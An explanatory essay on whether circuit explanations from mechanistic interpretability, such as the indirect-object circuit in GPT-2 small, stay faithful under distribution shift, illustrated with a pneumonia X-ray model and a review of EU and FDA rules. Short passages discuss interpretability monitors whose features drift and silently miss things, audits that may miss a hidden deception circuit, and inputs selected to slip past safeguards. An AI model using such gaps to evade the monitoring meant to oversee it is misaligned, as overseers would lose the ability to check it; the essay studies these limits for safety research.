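# Do circuit explanations of neural networks stay valid when inputs change? Robustness as a requirement for safety-critical use

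## What is a circuit, and what does it claim about a model?

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that researchers claim accounts for how the network performs a particular task. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to recover the procedures a network has learned by analyzing its internal computation, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. Early work was on image-recognition networks, but since about 2021 much of it has dealt with transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

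Researchers find a circuit by experimenting on a model with a set of example inputs, and they usually test it on more inputs of the same sort. These tests don't establish whether the circuit also explains the model's behavior on other kinds of input, which becomes an urgent question if people are to rely on circuits where mistakes could do serious harm.

### The transformer as a graph

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that circuit researchers have studied more than any other, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then copies information from those with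 high weights, which researchers say the head "attends" to. An MLP block is a small network of artificial neurons that processes each token's vector separately. Circuit studies usually treat heads and MLP blocks as the components, though some researchers study single neurons, and in image networks the components may be convolutional filters.

None of these components overwrites the work of another. Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers communicate through it. For a given token,

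$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j} + m_i$$

where $x_i$ is the stream on entry to layer $i$, $h_{i,j}$ is the output of head $j$ in that layer and $m_i$ is the output of the MLP block. After the last layer the model converts the sum into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

Because the stream is a sum, the input to any component is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier components. The model can therefore be drawn as a graph with an edge from every component to every later one, and a circuit is a selection from this graph. A researcher can change what one component passes to another, while leaving everything else alone, by replacing one term in the sum. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The number is large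 because each of the 144 heads has three separate inputs (the query and key determine where the head attends, and the value determines what it copies), and every earlier component feeds all three.

### The indirect object task

The most studied circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022), which examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filled with names from a list of 100 English first names and with places and objects from a short list, all single-token words. These sentences are the circuit's discovery set, the inputs on which researchers found it.

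They measured the model's performance by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the correct name's. This logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for "Mary" over "John", and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this metric more than the alternatives. A component that raises all names' logits equally doesn't change the difference, so the metric isolates the choice between the two names. It is also roughly additive, like the residual stream, so researchers can attribute a share of it to each component. One weakness is that the difference can grow when only the wrong name's logit falls.

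A simple procedure would solve the task:

1. Find all the names in the sentence so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this procedure.

### Finding the circuit

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine that circuit studies had mostly followed until then. A researcher picks a behaviour, collects prompts that elicit it and chooses a metric. The researcher then decides how finely to divide the model, and runs a long series of interventions to try to remove every component and edge that the behaviour does not need.

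The interventions require a corrupted version of each prompt, close to the original but without the information needed to complete it. For IOI, Wang and colleagues kept the template but used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, and no single name is the obvious answer.

The basic intervention, activation patching, takes three runs of the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a clean run on the original prompt, a corrupt run on the altered one, and a patch run in which the researcher replaces one component's output with its output from the other run. Suppose the model runs on the sentence about Mary and John, but one head's output is replaced with its output from the sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie. If the logit difference drops sharply, that head was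 supplying something the task needs. If it doesn't change, the head is probably irrelevant. Researchers can also place a clean output into a corrupt run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer.

Patching traces only the difference between the two prompts, so, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, it misses any component that does the same thing in both. In the IOI experiments, it misses whatever part of the model detects that a name should come next, because a name should come next in the corrupted sentences too. The choice of corruption therefore partly determines which components end up in the circuit.

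Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, a finer version of the method that changes what a head sends to chosen destinations and leaves its other connections alone. They first patched the direct path from each head to the logits and found three heads in the last layers that push the answer towards "Mary". These heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy what they attend to, so the researchers called them name movers. They then looked for earlier heads that determine where the name movers attend, found four, and repeated the search from those. They ended up with seven groups of heads.

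| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first and signal the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the end of the sentence, pick up that signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
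| Name movers | 3 | At the end of the sentence, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Push against the name they attend to, which lowers the model's confidence |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over much of the copying if a researcher disables the name movers |

The "S" in "S-inhibition heads" stands for the subject of the second clause, here John. The circuit matches the three-step procedure well but not exactly. The S-inhibition heads pass on both the identity and the position of the repeated name, and the researchers estimate that position counts for more than twice as much. Surprisingly, when Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads compensated. Such redundancy is a problem for patching, because if either of two components can do a job, disabling one shows no effect.

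The circuit also leaves out the MLP blocks by design. Wang and colleagues never intervened on them, and disabling all the MLP blocks after the first layer makes the model fail at the task. Their claim is about which attention heads matter when the rest of the model keeps running.

All this took a lot of manual work, and later methods automate the search. ACDC, an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, starts at the output and moves backwards through the graph, replacing each edge's contribution in turn with its value from the corrupted prompt. If the replacement increases the difference between the output and the full model's output by less than a set threshold, the algorithm permanently deletes the edge. On a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had identified.

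Testing edges one at a time becomes slow in a large model. Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which estimates each edge's effect instead. It multiplies the difference between the edge's corrupted and clean contributions by a gradient, which measures how much the result responds to small changes in the receiving component's input. EAP-IG averages this gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted prompts, because the gradient at the clean prompt alone can be near zero even for an edge with a large effect. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest estimated effects. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, a version of EAP-IG has the best average performance on MIB, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods.

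### Testing what remains

Whichever way researchers arrive at a circuit, they test it by running it in isolation. They cannot just cut the other components out, because the components that stay still need some input from them. So they ablate the rest: they replace the outputs of everything outside the circuit with values that carry no information about the current input. For a circuit that consists of edges, Hanna and colleagues write the input to a component $v$ as

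$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \left[\, i_e z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u \,\right]$$

where the sum runs over all edges $e$ from an earlier component $u$ into $v$. The switch $i_e$ is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if not, $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in the current run, and $z'_u$ is the replacement. With every switch at 1 this is the ordinary model. With every switch at 0 only the replacements get through.

Three replacements are common. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, which is simple but arbitrary, since the normal output may be far from zero and later components may depend on its usual level. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of inputs. This removes only the information that varies across the set, so the choice of set matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.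 Averaging over the IOI sentences themselves would have preserved the information that some name occurs twice, which is part of what the circuit has to detect. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a single other input, usually a corrupted prompt. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains how to do this for individual edges, so that one component can send its clean output to some later components and its corrupted output to others in the same run.

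The circuit's output under ablation then needs comparing with the full model's. How closely they match on the same inputs is the circuit's faithfulness, and the basic score is a ratio:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{logit difference of the circuit}}{\text{logit difference of the full model}}$$

The IOI circuit's logit difference was about 3.10 and the full model's was 3.56, a score of 87%. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues repeated the measurement on 200 sentences of the original kind in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) and got 3.119 and 3.484, just under 90%. Hanna and colleagues use a variant that first subtracts the model's score on corrupted prompts from both numbers, so that 0 means the circuit does no better than the model on corrupted prompts and 1 means it fully matches the model.

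The ideal faithfulness score is 1, and a higher score is not better. A circuit with a logit difference of 5 on these sentences would score 1.4, making it a worse description of GPT-2 small than the actual circuit, even though it would favor the correct name more strongly. Faithfulness therefore differs from task accuracy, which is how often the isolated circuit gives the correct answer, regardless of the full model's answer. Answering correctly where the model is wrong raises a circuit's task accuracy but lowers its faithfulness.

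The ratio is also fairly coarse because it uses only two tokens. GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of 49%, so the ratio leaves out about half of the model's prediction. ACDC uses a broader measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the full probability distributions of the model and the circuit and is zero when they are identical. The ratio also depends on the ablation method, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed for the IOI circuit and others.

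A circuit could get a perfect score and still omit parts that the model uses. Wang and colleagues tested for this by disabling the same heads in the circuit and in the full model and checking whether the two still behaved alike. The gap between their logit differences was small when they disabled heads at random or one group at a time. But when they searched for the combination that produced the largest gap, it reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference. The circuit is therefore missing parts of the model that contribute to IOI, even on the templates used to find it.

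### Inputs outside the discovery set

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to find or test a circuit or model and the inputs that occur in use. The wording may change, as when a system tested on formal letters starts to receive text messages. The inputs may include a new subgroup, as when a hospital uses a diagnostic model on children after trials on adults. The environment may also change, as when a car's vision system that did well on dry roads in daylight is used in snow at dusk. In each case the task is the same, but the earlier test results may no longer apply.

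An input is out-of-distribution relative to a particular set if inputs of its kind are absent or rare in that set. With circuits it is important to say which set, because an input can be common in the model's training data but absent from the inputs used to check the circuit. For example, "Mary had lunch with John, who then handed the bill to" is ordinary English, and GPT-2 small presumably met plenty of sentences like it in training, but it fits none of the 15 IOI templates and is therefore out-of-distribution for the circuit. A model normally works on a far wider range of inputs than anyone has checked a circuit on.

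Researchers have decent reasons to keep the discovery set narrow. A single template isolates a single procedure, and Conmy and colleagues consider it intractable for now to explain a language model's behaviour on everything it was trained on. But a narrow set limits what the result means. Heimersheim and Nanda write that activation patching "does not make statements for model behaviour outside these specific distributions". Nainani and colleagues observe that researchers typically find and analyse a circuit within one prompt format, and that the procedure gives no reason to expect the circuit to work for another.

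People hope for more than that. Wang and colleagues give predicting out-of-distribution behaviour as one reason to study mechanisms, and the three-step procedure reads like a general rule about names, with no mention of templates. The tests above bear on whether these heads reproduce the model's answers on these sentences. It is easy to mistake that for evidence of how the model identifies indirect objects in general, which a user would need to know to predict its answer to a new sentence. The procedure would fail if "Mary was happy" were added to the middle of the example, because both names would then occur twice and step 2 would discard them both. Several groups have since tried the IOI circuit on inputs its discoverers did not use, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso expected even minor shifts to widen the mismatches they had found on the original task.

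A published circuit is thus a claim about one model on one set of inputs, usually a single prompt template or a few close variants. The evidence for the IOI circuit covers GPT-2 small on 15 sentence patterns, with the other attention heads mean-ablated and the MLP blocks left running. Anyone who relies on the circuit for other patterns is assuming that it also applies to them.

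## Why would high-stakes uses need circuits that hold under distribution shift?

How much it matters if a circuit fails on new inputs depends on what people use the circuit for. Suppose a company trains a convolutional network to detect pneumonia, using chest X-rays from several hospitals. One of them, Hospital A, sees a lot of pneumonia, and its scanner stamps the same code in the corner of every image. Auditors study the model on Hospital A's X-rays and find a circuit of a few dozen filters that respond to cloudy patches in the lungs. When they ablate everything else, the circuit's scores closely match the full model's. Hospital B, whose scanner stamps nothing, adopts the model because of this audit.

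### Five uses of a circuit

| Use | What people would infer from the circuit | Inputs on which it has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining one past decision | This patient got a high score because of a cloudy patch in the left lung | That one X-ray |
| Finding and removing a fault | The model reads the stamp, and disabling certain filters will stop it | To find the fault, a few X-rays that show it; to remove it, every X-ray the repaired model will meet |
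| Auditing for hidden behaviour | The model has no other route to a diagnosis | Rare inputs that would trigger another route, which the auditors may not have |
| Monitoring in operation | While these filters drive the score, the diagnosis comes from the lungs | Each new X-ray as it arrives |
| Supporting a claim that the model is safe to deploy | The model will diagnose Hospital B's patients from their lungs | All X-rays within the stated conditions of use |

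Explaining a past decision requires the least robustness from a circuit. The X-ray already exists, so the auditors can run the circuit and the full model on it and compare the scores. They still need to do this, because a close average match over a thousand X-rays is weak evidence that the two match on the disputed one.

Finding a fault doesn't require much more, because researchers can check a suspected fault directly and lose only some time if they are wrong. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) studies a classifier for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Every positive case in its training data also has a chest drain, so the classifier can detect the treatment instead of the disease. The researchers use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features, each of which ideally stands for one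 thing. They then use a language model to check whether the image patches where a feature is most active show a spurious cue, such as a tube or printed text. If a feature is flagged for drains, someone can edit the drain out of an X-ray and see whether the diagnosis changes.

Removing the fault is harder, because the repair has to work on X-rays nobody has seen. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. For one of the systems, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in each image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty. Disabling the stamp-reading filters would leave the model many other clues to the hospital system, and other components might take over, as the backup name movers do in the IOI circuit.

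An audit for hidden behaviour usually concludes that the model has no mechanism for doing something bad. This conclusion matters most for inputs that would trigger the behaviour, but auditors who had those inputs could observe the behaviour directly. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) imagine a team that reports finding no circuit for deception after examining 30% of a model's computation, though the circuit may be in the other 70%. They recommend that auditors state which parts they examined and claim nothing about the rest.

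Barez and colleagues sketch a monitoring system that traces which internal features led to each word a chatbot generates. If a feature for explosives is activating one for potassium nitrate, the system pauses and calls a human reviewer. Because it traces a new circuit for each word, it doesn't depend on old circuits staying accurate. But its feature labels must stay accurate, so the "explosives" feature must still track explosives when users write in slang or another language.

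### The argument

For the uses that extend to inputs nobody has tested, the case for robust circuits runs as follows.

1. The inputs a model meets in use differ from the inputs on which people tested the circuit.
2. The use relies on the circuit for those new inputs.
3. A circuit can match the model on the test inputs and fail to match it on others.
4. A wrong explanation can do harm, because it gives people confidence in the model that they have no grounds for.
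5. So anyone who wants to use a circuit in this way should first show that it holds under the distribution shift they expect.

The evidence for the four premises is uneven.

### Do inputs change between test and use?

Medical imaging needs circuits that hold under distribution shift, because a network that works well at some hospitals can do worse at another. In 2018, Zech and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems and used them to study networks that detect pneumonia. Their best network was trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai, where 34.2% were positive, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays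 from the third, in Indiana.

The high score was misleading, so this result doesn't show that the network failed to read unfamiliar X-rays. The same network had an AUC of 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. It did better on the combined set because it could tell the hospitals apart, and ranking all Mount Sinai patients above all NIH patients is enough to give 0.861. Zech and colleagues confirmed this by building training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two systems. When pneumonia rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana (0.732) as on its home systems (0.739). When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on its home systems and 0.641 in Indiana.

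Shift can also occur within a single hospital. The networks distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its inpatient X-rays without error. The researchers learned only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the type of classifier that several groups had recently published for detecting COVID-19 from X-rays. The classifier lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. When they swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker.

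Those are old models, but newer ones have similar problems. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add a single disease to normal X-rays, then gave the edited images to publicly available classifiers, including two large foundation models. Every model they tested changed its predictions for diseases they had not added. For instance, adding fluid in the lungs changed the predicted probability of a hernia. The generator may have caused some of these changes, since it often enlarged the heart as well. But the most likely explanation is that the models have learned which diseases tend to occur together, and those patterns no longer hold when the patients change. *Mask of Truth*, a study of chest and eye images, also found that models performed much worse on outside data than on the training dataset.

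Inputs may also change because an attacker, or the pressure of training, selects for whatever gets past a safeguard.

These studies measured model accuracy and did not test circuits. They show that inputs change in ways that affect what models do.

### Does the use rely on the circuit there?

Hospital B could repeat the audit on its own X-rays instead of relying on the old circuit. This is probably practical for a small image classifier, and it would account for a stable difference such as the missing stamp, but not for a new scanner next year. Such repeat audits also don't seem to happen. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) write in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* that district hospitals and mobile screening units in poorer countries routinely receive models trained at large referral centres, and that nobody re-examines the models' internals on arrival.

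People can also rely on a circuit without meaning to. The explanation "the model detects pneumonia from cloudy patches in the lungs" reads as a general rule, like the three-step procedure for IOI, so a doctor at Hospital B will naturally assume it applies there.

High-stakes uses need a circuit that holds under distribution shift only when the decision to use the model depends on the circuit. If Hospital B tests the model on 5,000 of its own patients and would adopt it on those results alone, an error in the circuit explanation matters scientifically but does not affect the patients.

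### Can a circuit match the model at one hospital and fail at another?

Suppose, for example, that the model's pneumonia score, measured in log-odds, is the sum of two contributions. The lung filters contribute between −3 and 3, depending on the image. A second group of filters adds 1.5 whenever the stamp is present, because the model learned in training that Hospital A's patients are more likely to have pneumonia.

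Every X-ray from Hospital A has the stamp, so the stamp filters' average output equals their output on any single image. Replacing their output with that average, as mean ablation does, changes nothing, and the lung filters run as a circuit match the model perfectly. At Hospital B the stamp filters add nothing to the model's score, but the circuit still uses their average from Hospital A. The model's score is therefore 1.5 lower than the circuit's, which divides the predicted odds of pneumonia by about 4.5, and the circuit doesn't explain this difference.

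Recomputing the averages on Hospital B's X-rays would restore the match but hide the stamp's role again. To detect that role, the auditors would have to keep the old averages, mix X-rays from both hospitals, or edit the stamp.

Experiments on related kinds of explanation have found the same failure. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) replaced parts of small transformers with simplified versions, which researchers had hoped to study in place of the originals. The simplified models matched the originals well on familiar data but less well under several systematic shifts. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a toy network and then gradually distorted the network's inputs. The explanation became steadily less faithful as the distortion grew, but a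 version that adapts to the shift kept almost all of its faithfulness.

Neither experiment used circuits, and both used small networks. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did test circuits, and found large mismatches even on ordinary IOI sentences. That is enough to support the premise, which is only that a circuit can fail in this way. Direct tests are needed to find out how often published circuits fail on new kinds of input.

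Léo Dana, in a forum post from a 2023 AI alignment research programme, thinks researchers should distrust their interpretability tools by default. They study a model's internals partly because they can't be sure the model will generalize, and they can't be sure the tools will generalize either.

### Does a wrong explanation do harm?

The premise that high-stakes uses need circuits that hold under distribution shift has the least evidence behind it. Barez and colleagues suggest that false confidence may be the most insidious risk of mechanistic interpretability, but they argue from hypothetical cases, not from a study of people misled by a wrong circuit. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso think any safety measure built on circuits would need more robust ones, but concede that this is speculation until such measures exist.

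When a circuit stops matching the model, nothing signals the failure. Barez and colleagues make this point about interpretability tools in general, noting that a method of controlling a model can stop working without raising an error, and that a monitor whose features have drifted just misses things. Hospital B, reassured that the model looks at the lungs, might skip a trial on its own patients, or its radiologists might overrule the model less often than they should. The harm comes from relying on the explanation in place of these checks, so a wrong circuit does little damage where the checks still happen.

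So the premise is plausible but unmeasured. For a high-stakes use, plausibility is probably enough reason to ask for evidence of safety, since people don't usually wait for injuries before asking for it.

Circuit explanations need to hold under distribution shift when people use them to monitor a model, support safety claims, repair faults or justify negative audit findings. They don't need to when people use them to explain an old decision or to search for faults that someone will then check by other means. The requirement covers only the shifts users can expect, which for Hospital B are X-rays without a stamp, different scanners, a lower rate of pneumonia and perhaps younger patients. Whether any regulator demands such evidence, and how much would be enough, are separate questions.

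### Objections to the requirement

Barez and colleagues want mechanistic interpretability to be one layer in a defence in depth, alongside behavioural testing, adversarial evaluation and, where possible, formal verification. Extra layers lower the standard that each has to meet, but they help less when they miss the same faults. If two checks each miss 10% of faults, only 1% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 10% do when the misses are identical. An accuracy test and a circuit audit that both used Hospital A's X-rays would tend to miss the same faults, including reliance on the stamp. Anyone who counts a circuit as an extra layer therefore needs some idea of when it fails and whether the other layers fail at the same time.

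Distribution shift also limits behavioural tests, which look only at a model's outputs. Good accuracy at Hospital A doesn't establish good accuracy at Hospital B. The attraction of a circuit is that it might help predict how the model will behave on inputs that haven't been tested. DeGrave and colleagues point out that even a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut if the shortcut works there too. Suppose men are more likely than women to have COVID-19 at both hospitals. A model that estimates a patient's sex from the X-ray and guesses accordingly will beat chance at both, and detecting the shortcut would require examining how the model reached its answers.

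Muhumuza and Kalenzi believe they have found a fault that behavioural tests can't detect. They studied a vision transformer trained on ordinary photographs and identified an attention head that attends to text in the corner of the image in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. They then ablated the head in a version of the model that others had fine-tuned to diagnose chest diseases. Only 5% of the diagnoses changed, and X-rays on which the head attends to the text were affected no more than the rest. Ablating two more heads as well doubled the number of changes, but the two groups still didn't differ. They conclude that other components carry the same information, so the danger stays hidden until the model moves to a hospital with different labels. But the results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that the diagnoses don't depend on this head. Testing the classifier's accuracy at a second hospital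 could have helped to decide between the two explanations, but they didn't do this.

Others object that partial understanding is useful, and that demanding robustness amounts to demanding complete understanding. Researchers disagree about how complete an understanding safety requires. Barez and colleagues distinguish "ambitious" interpretability, which aims to explain the whole mechanism, from "pragmatic" interpretability, which aims only to help with a particular safety task. They warn against making full understanding a condition of deployment, because it may be unattainable, requiring it would delay useful systems, and partial understanding with good behavioural safeguards may be enough for general AI services. But they make an exception for high-stakes domains.

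Their survey also gives a reason to doubt that anyone could certify completeness. Between 2023 and 2025, three groups of researchers explained how small networks learn a type of abstract algebra, and each later group found the earlier explanations incomplete. But robustness doesn't require completeness. A circuit can leave out most of a model and still hold at Hospital B, as long as the omitted parts make little difference there. The lung circuit fails because it omits a small part that matters at that hospital.

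The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has proposed using models simple enough for people to read for high-stakes decisions, instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) cites her among the critics who warn that explanations added afterwards can misdescribe the model. A readable model is its own explanation, so the explanation stays accurate on new inputs. The model might still rely on the stamp, but people could see that it did.

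This seems right where a readable model performs well enough. Li notes that logistic regression and decision trees remain competitive in credit scoring, where the inputs are meaningful quantities such as the number of missed payments. It is much harder to write a readable rule for the pixels of an X-ray. Li also reports that readable models typically lose accuracy, but disputes that they have to. Hospitals that can't find a good enough readable model still have to explain an opaque one.

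Finally, perhaps no explanation could meet the requirement, because each one fails under some shift or other. Li proves a version of this. Suppose that on the original inputs an explanation's average error is within $\varepsilon_0$ of the true model's, but that in some region of those inputs it is worse by at least $\delta$. Now draw a fraction $\lambda$ of the inputs from that region and the rest from the original mix. The explanation's excess error is then at least

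$$\lambda\delta - \varepsilon_0$$

With $\varepsilon_0 = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the excess is at least 0.09, nine times the largest gap possible on the original inputs. Li's theorem is about errors in predicting outcomes, but the same arithmetic applies to mismatches between a circuit and its model.

The theorem assumes that a bad region exists, and one usually does when a circuit leaves out working parts of the model. This is a serious problem for uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who write that circuits used for guarantees or in safety-critical applications must describe the network's behaviour on all inputs. It is less serious if the circuit only has to hold under the expected shift. Dana describes robustness as a matter of degree, and the formula gives one way to express that degree, since the excess grows with the share of inputs in the bad region. Hospital B can try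 to estimate that share for its X-rays. The share is 100% when the stamp is missing, but if it is 1%, the circuit may still be good enough for some purposes.

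## Do current laws, standards and safety frameworks require it?

No law or framework discussed here explicitly requires companies to show that an explanation of a model stays accurate on new inputs. Companies that sell AI in Europe may have to explain a model's decisions and may have to make the model robust, but this would be a further requirement. European aviation guidance comes closest to requiring it, and a lawyer could argue that wording in the EU's AI Act does too.

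### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, such as credit scoring and recruitment. A system is also high-risk if it is part of a product that needs an independent safety assessment under the older laws listed in Annex I. Those laws cover medical devices, so the pneumonia model would normally be high-risk. The company that sells it would be the "provider" and Hospital B the "deployer".

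The duty to explain comes mainly from *Article 13*. The European Commission's consolidated text requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Providers' instructions must describe, "where applicable", what the system can do to explain its output. They must also state the tested levels of accuracy and robustness, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change them.

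The testing applies to the system's performance, while the explanation only has to be described. The company could apparently comply by telling Hospital B that the model displays the activity of its lung filters and reporting the model's accuracy. It would not have to test whether those filters still account for the score when the stamp is missing.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system recommends. The article has no similar warning about relying too much on the interpretation tools.

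Article 15 requires providers to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the system must perform consistently throughout its life. This protects Hospital B's patients from a model that gets worse on their X-rays, but it doesn't protect anyone from a wrong explanation. In the earlier example, the missing stamp lowers every score at Hospital B by 1.5. If the company lowers the threshold for a positive result by the same amount, the diagnoses will be as good as before, but the circuit will still predict the wrong scores and the hospital still won't know that the model reads stamps.

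A lawyer could argue that the Act implies more. Article 13 requires instructions to be "correct", and a statement that the model diagnoses from the lungs would be incorrect if the stamp also matters. Article 14 intends overseers to interpret outputs correctly, which they can't do with a misleading tool. This reading seems reasonable, but it relies on two general words, and a duty to be correct is weaker than a duty to test. It also doesn't specify which inputs a provider should test or how close a match is enough.

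Technical standards could fill in those details, since providers who follow the Act's official standards are presumed to comply. Those standards are late. In the meantime, the appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide to the Act, links explainability techniques to specific clauses of Article 13. A company following the guide might well offer a circuit as its explanation.

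### A right to an explanation

Under Article 86, people can ask a deployer to explain a decision it made using an Annex III system if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's text of *Article 86* requires the deployer to give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

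The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for this right. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An inaccurate explanation would defeat that purpose. If a bank tells an applicant that missed payments lowered her credit score, when the model lowered it because of her postcode, she will dispute the wrong thing. Yet Article 86 doesn't require the bank to check its explanation against the model.

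The right also doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, so most patients at Hospital B couldn't use it. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right will probably have limited practical effect, partly because EU data protection law already contains an equivalent right.

### When these duties apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Articles 13 to 15, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The legislators blamed delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

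The right to an explanation in Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, the date the Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025) gave consumers. But the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear how much anyone can do with the right before December 2027.

Systems already on sale get a longer exemption. If the company lawfully sells a single copy of the pneumonia model before August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Selling the model to a hospital with different scanners and patients changes the inputs but not the design, so the exemption can continue even though this kind of change makes an old explanation unreliable. Even exempt systems must comply by 2 August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities.

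The Omnibus may also reduce the duties for some products. By August 2027 the Commission has to specify where older product laws already give equivalent protection, and it can limit Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act accordingly. The Commission could easily conclude that medical device law already covers robustness and overlook the accuracy of explanations, which neither that law nor the AI Act mentions separately.

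### General-purpose models

The Act's high-risk rules mainly cover particular uses. It has separate rules on "systemic" risks from the most capable general-purpose models, and the Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with those rules. Signatories agree to evaluate their models rigorously, which includes external validity, meaning that the results should be a usable guide to how the model behaves outside the evaluation.

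This comes closer to a robustness requirement than anything in Articles 13 to 15. A signatory that offered a circuit as evidence would arguably have to show that the circuit applied beyond the prompts used to find it. But the code largely leaves the choice of methods to signatories, and most of its examples are tests of behaviour, such as benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures). A developer can therefore meet the standard without studying the model's internals.

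OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to these EU rules and to a California law on catastrophic risks. It draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. Such a standard can require a company to have a process for validating its tools, but an engineer can't use it to determine whether a particular circuit has passed validation.

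### Medical devices and aviation

Medical regulators have more experience with products that are used in new conditions after approval. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on what manufacturers should submit for approval. It recommends test data that represent the device's intended patients and sites, results for relevant subgroups, and plans to monitor performance afterwards. A manufacturer that followed it would probably notice the pneumonia model's problems in Indiana.

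The FDA also lets manufacturers get some changes authorized in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their risks. A company could use one to retrain the pneumonia model on each new hospital's X-rays without applying again each time. The tests would check whether the retrained device is still safe and effective. But retraining can change the model's mechanism without reducing its accuracy, so a circuit found in the first version might not describe later ones.

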